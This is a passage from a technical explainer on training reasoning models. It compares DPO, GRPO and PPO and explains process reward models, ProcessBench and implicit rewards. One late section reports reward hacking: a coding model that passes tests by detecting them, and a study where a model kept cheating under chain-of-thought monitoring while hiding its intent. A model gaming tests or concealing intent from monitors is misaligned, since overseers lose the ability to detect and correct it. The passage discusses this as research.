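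On this account, online training should help a lot in mathematics. Checking the answer to the pens problem means comparing one number with £13, while solving it takes several correct steps. Swamy and colleagues expect a wider gap on tasks that need longer planning. In chat, recognising a polite email is also easier than writing one, so online training should help there too, but less when the reply is only a word or two. These predictions are extrapolations, because Swamy and colleagues experimented only on summaries.

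Meta's results fit the predictions but don't test them well. In mathematics, the checker is a program that has the right answer, so it gives every new solution a correct label that the stored data did not contain. Online training could gain from these extra labels even if the account were wrong. The chat reward model had also learned from preferences outside the experiment. Because accuracy and win rate are different scales, we can't tell from the scores which task gains more.

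### Where GRPO still leads

In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found that GRPO did clearly better than DPO at training models to obey constraints that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a list of required keywords. Both methods used the same prompts and checking functions. The starting models were two versions of the Allen Institute's 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, taken before and after its own DPO stage.

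| Starting model | Test | Before | Further DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after SFT | IFEval | 72.8 | 76.9 | 85.8 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | IFBench | 20.7 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | IFEval | 81.1 | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | IFBench | 25.5 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

GRPO led by 9 to 10 points on IFEval, whose types of constraint also appeared in the training prompts. On IFBench, which tests 58 new types, it led by 3.4 and 1.3 points. IFBench has only 300 prompts, so each score has a sampling error of about 2.6 points. GRPO was therefore much better on the types of constraint seen in training, but there is little evidence that this advantage extends to new ones.

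DPO in this comparison was offline, with pairs from five other models, mostly much larger ones. GRPO trained on 16 of the model's own responses to each prompt. Its reward added up the constraints that a response satisfied, so it could give partial credit, whereas a DPO pair treated a response that missed one constraint out of five the same as one that missed all five. The researchers also set $\beta$ to 5, compared with the usual 0.1. In the standard loss this would keep the model very close to its reference, although such values are normal in versions of DPO that divide log-probabilities by length. The experiment is good evidence that online GRPO beats offline DPO on other models' responses, but it leaves open whether GRPO would beat online DPO.

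GRPO improved instruction following but made conversation worse. The team's final GRPO model, trained from the DPO version of Tülu 3, scored 92.2% on IFEval, but its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. When asked to solve a word problem about flower prices and include certain keywords in the answer, one model just repeated the keywords. Combining the constraint checks with a general reward model brought the AlpacaEval 2 score back up to 31.6%, with a lower 86.1% on IFEval.

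### DPO first, then verifiable rewards

Developers can use both methods. Tülu 3 was trained with SFT, then DPO, and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Pyatkin and colleagues report its scores after each stage.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| IFEval | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
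| BBH | 69.7 | 68.7 | 69.0 |

DPO contributed 8.1 of the 11.4 points gained on GSM8K after SFT, and nearly all of the gain on AlpacaEval. It lowered the score on BBH's mixed reasoning tasks by a point. A single DPO stage therefore improved both chat and school mathematics, unlike in Eurus. The scores don't show that the DPO stage was necessary, because longer reinforcement learning might have produced the same gains.

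The GRPO experiments on constraints offer a more direct test, because they started from both the SFT and DPO versions of the model. The DPO version led by 8.3 points on IFEval before GRPO and by 3.9 points afterwards. On IFBench its lead shrank from 4.8 points to 2.0. Ettinger and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Olmo 3 Think, where the DPO model remained ahead after reinforcement learning. In both cases DPO was useful preparation, but reinforcement learning could also supply part of its benefit.

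### What each regime costs

The order also makes practical sense, because offline DPO takes much less compute than online reinforcement learning. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, divide online reinforcement learning into a loop of generation, assessment and training. A standard PPO set-up uses four large models in this loop, while GRPO needs only the policy and the reference model if a program checks the answers. Offline DPO uses the same two models but skips the generation.

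The table gives a rough estimate of the difference in compute, where one unit is one forward pass of the model over one response. Generating a response takes about 1 unit, and training on it takes about 3, because the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. We assume that each problem gets eight sampled solutions, a program checks the answers, and all the models are the same size. "Scoring" in the table means forward passes through the reference model and, in PPO, the value model.

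| Method | Generation | Scoring | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO, existing pairs | 0 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Offline DPO, own samples | 8 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Semi-online or online DPO | 8 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| GRPO | 8 | 8 | 24 | 40 |
| PPO | 8 | 16 | 48 | 72 |

DPO trains on only two of the eight solutions, which accounts for most of the computation it saves over GRPO. Offline DPO needs as much computation as online DPO if it samples its own solutions and uses each problem once. It needs less when developers reuse the pairs for several passes or several models.

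The count understates the time that generation takes. A model can process all the tokens of a finished response at once, but it must generate them one at a time, which Besta and colleagues identify as the main bottleneck in running time. In fully online training, the training processors may have to wait for new responses, and the generating processors for new weights. The Meta experiments used 32 processors for training and another 8 for generation. With semi-online DPO, the generating processors can work through all the prompts of an interval in parallel while training continues. This saves time with little apparent loss, since refreshing the weights only every 100 updates did not reduce accuracy in mathematics.

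That result may not hold for long chains of thought. Mathematical solutions in the Meta runs could be at most 2,048 tokens long, and Xu and colleagues limited programs to 1,024. Differences in log-probability add up over tokens, so the same small change in a model makes a long response much more off-policy than a short one. If each token becomes 0.1% less probable on average, a 2,000-token solution becomes about 7 times less probable, and a 20,000-token one about 500 million times. Refreshing the samples less often saves more time when chains are long, but the old samples may also be more harmful.

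## How are reward models trained to judge solutions and steps?

A reward model for reasoning is usually a language model with an added scoring layer. Developers train it on pairs of solutions, on single solutions marked right or wrong, or on steps marked right or wrong. Labels for whole solutions are easy to obtain, and a model trained on them can pick the best of several finished solutions almost as well as one trained on steps. Locating an error is much harder, and how well a model does it depends heavily on who or what labelled the steps.

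Unlike a program that checks final answers, a reward model can score unfinished solutions and can be used at test time, when nobody has the answer. However, it makes mistakes.

### From a language model to a score

The scoring layer outputs a single number at each position. In an outcome reward model, the number at the last token is the score $r$ of the whole solution.

If the training data are pairs, the loss is the Bradley-Terry loss from RLHF. If they are single solutions with a checked answer, the usual loss is

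$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORM}}=-y\log\sigma(r)-(1-y)\log\sigma(-r),$$

where $y$ is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one. After training, $\sigma(r)$ estimates the probability that the solution is correct. This loss doesn't need pairs, so the model can also learn from problems that the sampling model always or never solves. One solution to the pens problem that ends in £17 is already a complete training example.

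The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which a language model generates $N$ solutions and the reward model selects the highest-scoring one. A reward model can also guide a search by scoring partial solutions, so that the search extends only the promising ones. In reinforcement learning, its scores can replace those of a checker.

### The Eurus objective

Yuan and colleagues built a 7-billion-parameter reward model from their fine-tuned Mistral model. They had seen DPO push the rewards of chosen solutions below zero, and they wanted to prevent this in the reward model. On pairs from UltraInteract, they minimised

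$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)-\log\sigma(r_w)-\log\sigma(-r_l).$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry loss. The second pushes the chosen solution's score above zero, and the third pushes the rejected solution's score below zero. The added layer outputs these scores directly, whereas DPO derives them from a ratio of probabilities.

The table gives the loss for one pair at three different levels, always with a margin of 1.

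| Chosen score | Rejected score | Bradley-Terry term | Two absolute terms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 1.440 | 1.753 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.313 | 0.948 | 1.261 |
| −1.0 | −2.0 | 0.313 | 1.440 | 1.753 |

The Bradley-Terry term is the same in every row, while the absolute terms favour scoring the correct solution above zero and the incorrect one below it. Together, the two absolute terms are the outcome reward model's loss on one correct and one incorrect solution. They therefore make zero the boundary between right and wrong for every problem, whereas under the Bradley-Terry term alone the boundary can differ between problems.

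Yuan and colleagues used only the Bradley-Terry term on chat pairs. This makes sense because the worse of two polite emails may still be good, and pushing its score below zero would mark it as a failure.

It is less obvious why the absolute terms should help the model rank two solutions to the same problem, since shifting both scores equally doesn't change their order. A shared boundary might force the model to learn signs of correctness that hold across problems. With the Bradley-Terry term alone, the rejected solutions' scores stayed positive for most of training and the chosen solutions' scores were unstable.

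### Results on RewardBench

RewardBench contains pairs of responses and measures how often a reward model gives the better one a higher score, so random guessing would score 50%. Its reasoning pairs cover mathematics and code. The Chat-Hard pairs are conversations in which the worse answer looks convincing. Yuan and colleagues removed parts of the loss and of the data one at a time.

| Version of the reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
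|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss and data | 96.5 | 65.3 | 80.7 | 87.0 |
| Without the absolute terms | 96.4 | 59.9 | 79.5 | 77.5 |
| Without the Bradley-Terry term | 96.8 | 58.5 | 83.8 | 84.2 |
| Without UltraSafety | 96.5 | 66.2 | 67.7 | 81.7 |
| Without UltraSafety and UltraFeedback | 95.1 | 61.1 | 63.7 | 73.4 |

Removing the absolute terms lowered the reasoning score by 9.5 points, compared with 2.8 for removing the Bradley-Terry term. On Chat-Hard, removing either lowered the score by 5 to 7 points. The absolute terms therefore seem to matter most for reasoning, where every solution is either right or wrong.

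Other results make this less certain. On the mathematical questions in AutoJ, another set of comparisons, the model scored 82.5% with or without the absolute terms and 92.5% without the Bradley-Terry term. Removing UltraSafety lowered the reasoning score by 5.3 points, although it supplied only about 3,000 of some 800,000 training pairs and none of its pairs were about mathematics or code. Part of that drop may be variation between training runs, in which case the smaller differences in the table mean little.

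In the data experiment, removing UltraFeedback as well as UltraSafety lowered the reasoning score by a further 8.3 points, so general chat preferences apparently helped the reward model judge mathematics and code. This agrees with Qu and colleagues' finding that DPO on UltraFeedback raised GSM8K scores.

A reward model's score on ordinary chat pairs is a poor predictor of its score on reasoning. Starling-RM-7B, an earlier reward model, scored 98.0% on Chat but 43.4% on Chat-Hard and 74.6% on reasoning. PairRM scored 90.2% on Chat but 60.0% on reasoning.

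Even the reasoning score doesn't reliably predict how useful a reward model will be. Starling-RM-34B scored 90.3% on reasoning, higher than the Eurus model. But when Yuan and colleagues used each model to choose among up to 16 solutions by a Mistral chat model, Starling-RM-34B lowered accuracy on MATH and the Eurus model raised it. Choosing the best of many solutions is a stricter test than ranking pairs, because a single wrong solution with an inflated score can be chosen over all the correct ones.

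The Eurus reward model also helped guide a tree search, raising the Mistral model's accuracy from 25.8% to 46.6% on 500 GSM8K problems and from 6.4% to 9.2% on 500 MATH problems. With Starling-RM-7B in its place, accuracy reached 44.8% and 6.6%, so most of the GSM8K gain did not depend on the Eurus objective.

### Step labels from people

A process reward model outputs a score at the end of every step. Its loss is the outcome loss applied once per step, with $y$ now indicating whether that step is correct. These step labels are difficult to obtain because there is no stored answer to check each step against.

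In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label each step in solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral. A model based on GPT-4 wrote the solutions. Labellers used "neutral" for ambiguous steps, such as those that were valid but unhelpful. They could see the final answer but not a reference solution, since a reference solution might have biased them towards one method. In almost all of the work, they stopped labelling at the first negative step.

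The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To make the most of the labellers' time, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model. Only about 14% of the solutions reached the correct answer, yet 73% of the labelled steps were correct. Whole-solution DPO penalises the correct steps in a rejected solution along with the error.

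The GPT-4-based generator solved 78.2% of 500 MATH problems, which later became the MATH500 test, when the process reward model chose among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, the process reward model scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting, which takes the most common final answer.

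That comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two reward models learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which a large process reward model supplied the labels instead of humans. They trained small reward models on identical solutions, with labels either for every step up to the first error or for the whole solution. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data tested.

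The experiment also showed that outcome labels, which judge a whole solution, worked better when they came from the large reward model than from checking the final answer. The large model could reject a solution that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, while an answer checker marks it correct.

Uesato and colleagues had earlier found no difference in final accuracy between supervising whole solutions and supervising each step on school word problems. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the smaller amount of step data. School problems also have fewer steps, so there is less to gain from labelling each one.

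### Step labels from sampled continuations

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with sampling. For each step, a language model continues the solution from that point several times, and a program checks the final answers. The step's soft label is the share of continuations that reach the correct answer. Its hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

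In the failed congruence solution, step 4 gives 30 instead of 15. Suppose 6 of 8 continuations from the end of step 3 reach the right answer, but only 1 of 8 from the end of step 4 does, perhaps because it corrects the slip. The soft labels are then 0.75 for step 3 and 0.125 for step 4, and the drop of 0.625 shows that something went wrong in step 4. But both steps get a hard label of 1, which marks the faulty step as good.

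Sampling more continuations makes this mistake more likely. If a model recovers from an error 10% of the time, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. Wang, Li and colleagues checked 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more. They used eight for their training data and found little difference between training on hard and soft labels.

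A stricter rule can instead reject correct steps. Suppose a correct step leaves a model with a 25% chance of solving a hard problem. At least one of eight continuations will succeed 90% of the time, but at least four will succeed only 11% of the time. Requiring four successes would therefore usually reject the step.

Continuations can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. In the pens problem, a wrong step uses a price of £3 a pack and gets £12. A continuation that then misreads the notebook's price as £1 reaches the correct total of £13. Because the two errors cancel, the program counts this as a success and gives the wrong step a hard label of 1, which reflects neither error.

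Sampled labels still gave useful reward models. Choosing among 256 solutions to each problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Math-Shepherd picked a correct one for 44.5% of MATH500 problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for majority voting. On GSM8K, the process reward model beat the outcome model by only 1.4 points. Wang, Li and colleagues also used its scores as rewards in PPO, which raised a Mistral model's MATH score from 28.6% to 33.0%. PPO with an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%.

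### One score from many steps

A process reward model scores each step, so comparing solutions requires combining each solution's step scores into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores, which gives the probability that every step is correct if the steps' errors are independent. Wang, Li and colleagues take the lowest score. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) follows earlier practice by multiplying scores from models that classify steps and taking the lowest score from models that output other kinds of score.

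Multiplying step scores and taking their minimum can rank different solutions highest. Five steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.77, while twenty such steps have a product of 0.36, so multiplication favours short solutions. The minimum is 0.95 in both cases, but it ignores how many steps are doubtful.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that neither the product nor the minimum suits scores learned from sampled continuations. Such a score estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, much like the value of a partial solution in PPO. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a hard problem after each of five correct steps, and the sixth step completes the solution, the product of the scores is only 0.03. The last score alone describes the whole solution. In their tests, it worked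 better than the product or minimum for models trained on sampled labels, but worse for models trained on human or judge labels.

A process reward model becomes an outcome reward model if only its last step score is used to judge a solution. Some process reward models behave this way even when the step scores are combined by other rules. In four of the models that Zhang and colleagues examined, including Math-Shepherd's, the final step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions, so the choice between solutions often depended on the final answer.

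### Who finds the first error?

Best-of-N selection can't show whether a reward model judges the steps correctly, because it counts any chosen solution with the right final answer as a success. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a more direct test. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve language models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. For each solution, a reward model has to find the first wrong step or report that there is none.

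Mathematicians with doctoral-level expertise labelled the solutions. Three had to agree on the location of the first error, and Zheng and colleagues discarded a solution if no three of five labellers agreed. They dropped about 30% of solutions in total, so the test may omit some of the hardest cases.

Among solutions with correct final answers, the share labelled as having at least one error was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Checking only the final answer is therefore nearly harmless for school problems but unreliable as a test of reasoning at olympiad level.

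The ProcessBench score is the harmonic mean, or F1, of a model's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on correct solutions, so a model cannot score well by approving everything. One model trained on Math-Shepherd's data accepted 95.0% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors. The ordinary average of these accuracies is 49.5%, but the F1 is 7.7%.

Zhang and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to compare sources of labels. They measured best-of-8 selection by average accuracy over seven mathematics and science tests, on which majority voting scored 66.2%.

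| Source of step labels | Training samples | Best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Continuations, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge model, same Qwen solutions | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave by far the best ProcessBench score with the least data. The second and third rows differ only in their labels, so they give the cleanest comparison. In those rows, the judge model, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model that read each step, gave better labels than sampling.

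Sampling did best on GSM8K, with an F1 of 74.0%, compared with 68.2% for human labels and 60.9% for the judge. On Omni-MATH its F1 fell to 19.8%, compared with 44.3% for human labels and 36.1% for the judge. This fits the explanation that lucky answers corrupt sampled labels, since lucky answers are rare on GSM8K and common on Omni-MATH. But they can't explain why the sampling-trained model also accepted only 54.4% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions. Correct steps with few successful continuations probably contributed as well.

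All four reward models did worse than majority voting at best-of-8 selection. The model trained on human labels came third, although it was the best at finding errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that best-of-8 selection penalises a good process reward model for giving low scores to solutions that reach the right answer despite faulty steps. However, the best-of-8 averages differ by less than two points, so their order isn't strong evidence.

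To improve their labels, Zhang and colleagues combined sampling with the judge and kept only solutions where both methods located the error in the same place. Training on the remaining 40% or so of the data worked about as well as training on the judge's labels for the full set. After filtering, hard labels were clearly better than soft ones, and counting a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeded worked better than any stricter threshold. The judge can presumably catch many of the false positives that this lenient rule lets through.

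Their released models were trained on this kind of filtered data. The next table compares them with an outcome reward model from the same Qwen family.

| Reward model | Best of 8 | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Process, 7 billion parameters | 67.6 | 73.5 |
| Process, 72 billion parameters | 69.3 | 78.3 |
| Outcome, 72 billion parameters | 68.9 | 38.9 |

The two larger models were almost equally good at choosing solutions, but the process reward model was about twice as good at locating errors. Step labels therefore add little for selecting a finished answer, at least with eight candidates. They matter more for search, step-level training and checking whether the reasoning supports the answer.

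General language models can also find errors when prompted. In the original ProcessBench tests, GPT-4o scored 61.9% and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, scored 71.5%. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9%, higher than any of the trained reward models. These models can write out a check of each step before answering, while a standard process reward model must output its score immediately.

GPT-4o located the first error in only 54.4% of faulty MATH solutions. Step-DPO used GPT-4, a related model, to locate first errors, so many of its preference pairs may have started at the wrong step. GPT-4's task was somewhat easier, because every solution it checked was known to have a wrong answer.

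### Reward models in 2026

Newer methods have not clearly outperformed the Qwen models. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *GPRM*, trained a reward model that writes an analysis before it judges a step. Using its verdicts on the earlier steps and the text of the later ones, the model checks whether the step follows from the earlier ones, contains an error, helps solve the problem and holds up in light of the later steps. The 14-billion-parameter version scored 75.8% on ProcessBench, below the 78.3% of Qwen's larger model and well below o1-mini. The 4-billion-parameter version scored 74.3%, slightly more than Qwen's 7-billion-parameter model, so the main gain is similar performance from a smaller model.

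Reading ahead helps with long chains of thought, in which a model may try an approach that fails and then backtrack. A reward model that sees only the text so far can wrongly mark the failed attempt as the first error. Adding the later steps cut the share of wrongly located errors from 37.6% to 15.7%. In a search, though, the later steps don't exist yet, so GPRM needs extra computation to complete each candidate before scoring it.

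*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) also found Qwen's process reward model strongest overall on ProcessBench, although the paper's own method did better on the MATH portion. It attributes Qwen's lead to large-scale step supervision. The GPRM comparison includes no general language model from 2025 or 2026, so it doesn't show how well current models find errors when prompted.

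Much recent work tries to reduce the effort of labelling. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) labels each step based on how far it moves the model towards the known answer, and the resulting reward model beat one trained on sampled continuations on all four parts of ProcessBench. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses no step labels, and its reward model's F1 was 8 points higher than a prompted judge model's on GSM8K and 14 points higher on OlympiadBench.

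Formal proofs can provide step labels that don't depend on a model's judgement. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes step labels from Lean, a language in which a program can check every step of a proof, and uses them to train a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose. Confident wording might still sway the trained verifier, even though it can't affect the proof checker.

### Should training reward the written steps?

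Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is safer as well as more accurate. It rewards reasoning that people have approved, so the model's steps should be easier to follow. A model rewarded only for its final answer can reach it by any route, including one that exploits a flaw in the reward. The ProcessBench labels support part of this argument, because on the hardest problems about half of the solutions with correct answers contained at least one error that an answer checker would have missed.

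The usual objection is that training may teach a model to write steps that score well instead of steps that are sound. A process reward model is itself learned, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that it brings back the exploitable rewards that answer checkers had removed. Suppose a coding model writes that it will pass the tests by detecting them, and a grader penalises the remark. The model can avoid the penalty by dropping the plan or by leaving it out of the written reasoning, and both earn the same reward if the tests still pass.

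Lightman and colleagues' results don't address this problem, because they never trained the model that wrote the solutions against the reward model. Wang, Li and colleagues did, and accuracy rose, so the reward was useful at that scale. But the reward model then became less useful for choosing among solutions. Before PPO, choosing with the reward model scored 37.3% on MATH500, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After PPO, it scored 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for majority voting. Wang, Li and colleagues think the reward model was too weak to judge the improved model. The improved model might also have learned to write wrong solutions that score well, but the outcome reward model showed a similar reversal. The final gap is also only about six problems.

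More direct evidence comes from a 2025 OpenAI study, in which Baker, Huizinga and colleagues trained a reasoning model on coding tasks while a second model penalised signs of cheating in its chain of thought. Under strong pressure, the model kept cheating, but its chain of thought no longer showed the intention to cheat. As of September 2026, OpenAI's stated practice was to hide the chain of thought from automated graders during reinforcement learning so that it would remain useful for spotting misbehaviour.

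The danger is smaller when a grader checks only whether a calculation is right than when it judges intentions or general quality, where appearance counts for more. A model can't make $-2505+12\times210=30$ correct by rewording it, although it could leave the calculation out.

DPO has the same problem even without a separate reward model, because it trains directly on the written chain, so whatever selects the pairs also shapes how the model writes. Wording doesn't affect an answer checker, but a judge used to select coherent or well-verified reasoning can reward chains that only look that way. This does less damage in offline DPO than in online DPO with a judge, where the judge scores the model's new wording in every round.

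## Which other sources of reward are used for reasoning?

Besides reward models with a scoring layer, developers use DPO's implicit reward, models that write a critique before giving a verdict, and programs that check answers or run tests. When a program can check the answer, it is usually the safest choice for reinforcement learning, because it is harder for the trained model to exploit than a learned reward. The implicit reward can score individual steps without step labels, but it depends heavily on wording. Models that write critiques can also judge proofs and open questions, but they require more compute.

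| Source of reward | What it needs | Cost of scoring one solution | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reward | Solutions labelled right or wrong | One forward pass through each of two models | Unfamiliar wording, unreliable step scores |
| Written critique | A capable model, usually trained on trusted verdicts | Generating hundreds or thousands of tokens | Invented errors, persuasive mistakes |
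| Program | A stored answer, tests or a formal specification for each problem | Usually very little | Anything the answer, tests or specification leave out |

### Step scores from whole-solution labels

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

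Adding up the log-ratio terms for the tokens in one step gives a score for that step. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this to avoid labelling steps. It trains a model on solutions labelled right or wrong, with any loss that uses the log-ratio, and then computes the step scores from that model.

Let $q_k$ be the total reward of the first $k$ steps, $y_{\le k}$. For any trained model and reference model,

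$$q_k=\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\mid x,y_{\le k}\big].$$

Because $e^{r/\beta}$ equals $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, averaging it over the reference model's continuations leaves only the ratio for the first $k$ steps. The score of a partial solution therefore combines the scores of all the ways the reference model might finish it, approaching their average when $\beta$ is very large and their maximum when $\beta$ is very small. Math-Shepherd's soft labels are averages over sampled continuations and its hard labels are maximums, so Yuan, Li and colleagues argue that a score between the two should be more accurate than either.

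The formula also holds for a badly trained model. It guarantees that the step scores agree with the model's own scores for complete solutions, but those scores may be wrong.

The failed solution to the pens problem finds four packs, multiplies by £3 and adds £5 to reach £17. If the log-ratios of these three steps are $+2$, $-24$ and $-6$, the step scores at $\beta=0.05$ are 0.1, −1.2 and −0.3. The multiplication, where the error is, gets the lowest score. Log-ratios of $-6$, $-4$ and $-18$ would give the same total of −1.4 and fit the label "wrong" equally well, but the last step would get the lowest score.

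### A good judge and a poor solver

To test the method, Yuan, Li and colleagues sampled eight solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of about 33,000 UltraInteract problems, checked the answers, and trained the same model with four different losses. They used each trained model to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem, scoring each solution by its lowest step score. Three models of different strengths, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated the candidate solutions. The table gives each trained model's average accuracy over these nine settings and its accuracy when solving the MATH500 problems itself. Cross-entropy is the outcome loss from the last section, with the log-ratio as the score.

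| Training | Choosing solutions | Solving problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 45.2 |
| DPO | 50.4 | 25.8 |
| NCA | 49.4 | 35.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 48.4 | 28.6 |
| KTO | 45.7 | 46.6 |
| Step labels from Math-Shepherd's method | 47.8 | – |

DPO was best at choosing solutions, scoring 2.6 points higher than a process reward model trained on sampled step labels. The untrained model's log-probabilities alone did as well as KTO, so KTO's training added nothing here. The main advantage of avoiding step labels is that it takes less computation. Sampling eight continuations after each of ten steps takes 80 extra samples per solution, and the whole Math-Shepherd procedure used 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. Adding sampled step labels to the DPO version did not improve it, and adding chat pairs from UltraFeedback made almost no difference.

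In the last column, DPO cut the model's accuracy by 19 points, even though the responses came from the model itself and the labels were reliable. This shows that a model can get better at ranking solutions while getting worse at writing them. It isn't a fair test of DPO as a way to train solvers, because the team chose $\beta$ for the quality of the reward model.

This can happen partly because probabilities must sum to one. If the reference model solves a problem with probability $p$, the average implicit reward of its correct solutions can't exceed $\beta\log(1/p)$. With $p=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, that limit is only 0.035. Training can therefore separate the reference model's correct solutions from its wrong ones mainly by making the wrong ones much less probable, and the probability they lose need not go to correct ones.

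### Updating the reward during reinforcement learning

A fixed reward model becomes less reliable as training changes the policy's solutions. Step labels are too expensive to collect again in every round, but outcome labels from a program cost almost nothing. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents PRIME, a method that uses these outcome labels to keep updating the reward model during training.

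PRIME starts with three copies of one SFT model, which serve as the policy, the reward model and the frozen reference model. In each round the policy generates several solutions to each problem (four in the main experiment), and a program checks them. PRIME filters the problems by how often the policy solved them. It then trains the reward model on the remaining solutions with the cross-entropy loss, and uses the log-ratios as a reward for each token. It adds the advantage from these token rewards to the advantage from the checked answers, and updates the policy with PPO's clipped loss.

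Cui and colleagues applied PRIME to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model. Its average score rose from 28.8 before reinforcement learning to 41.0 after 240 steps, compared with 36.9 when the reward came only from checked answers. With PRIME, the score reached 43.9 after 592 steps. They also report that PRIME was 2.5 times as sample-efficient as training on checked answers alone, and that updating the reward model during training was essential.

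*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) also found a large gain from PRIME, from 23.3 to 36.0 on average. It argues that the quality of PRIME's token scores is limited by a reward model that is still learning during the run, and instead takes token scores from an existing process reward model. Because PRIME also needs binary outcomes, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) trains the implicit reward for multi-turn agents on pairs of attempts with a DPO-style loss, and trains the policy with reinforcement learning.

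### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

An explicit reward model applies a scoring layer to the hidden representation of the whole response, while an implicit one uses the probabilities of the response's tokens. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same language models, using the same data and Bradley-Terry loss, and found that the implicit models often generalised worse.

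A small experiment used statements as prompts, with four handwritten responses that agreed as the chosen responses and four that disagreed as the rejected ones. Explicit and implicit reward models both learned to rank these perfectly. On paraphrases of the responses, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit models ranked only about 2% correctly. Random guessing would score 50%, so the implicit models had learned to prefer the paraphrases with the wrong meaning.

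The explanation is that different words compete for probability. After an update on a pair, the explicit reward of a new response changes in proportion to

$$\langle h_{\mathrm{new}},\,h_w-h_l\rangle,$$

where $h$ is the hidden representation of a prompt and response. If the new response means much the same as the chosen one, its representation is probably similar and its reward rises. For an implicit reward, each such comparison between a token $a$ in the new response and a token $b$ in a training response carries a coefficient:

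$$\rho=\mathbb{1}[a=b]-p_b(a)-p_a(b)+\sum_v p_a(v)\,p_b(v).$$

Here $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the model's next-token probabilities at the positions of $a$ and $b$. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4 at both positions, and the chosen response says "Yes". The coefficient is $1-0.6-0.6+0.52=0.32$ for a new "Yes" but $0-0.4-0.6+0.52=-0.48$ for a new "Sure". Training on "Yes" therefore lowers the reward of "Sure", although the two words mean the same thing.

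The derivation assumes that training leaves the hidden representations fixed. Razin, Lin and colleagues dropped this assumption in their experiments. They trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on either UltraFeedback or RewardMATH, a set of mathematical comparisons. The table shows how often the models ranked a pair correctly.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
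| UltraFeedback | New UltraFeedback pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased and translated UltraFeedback pairs | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | New RewardMATH pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
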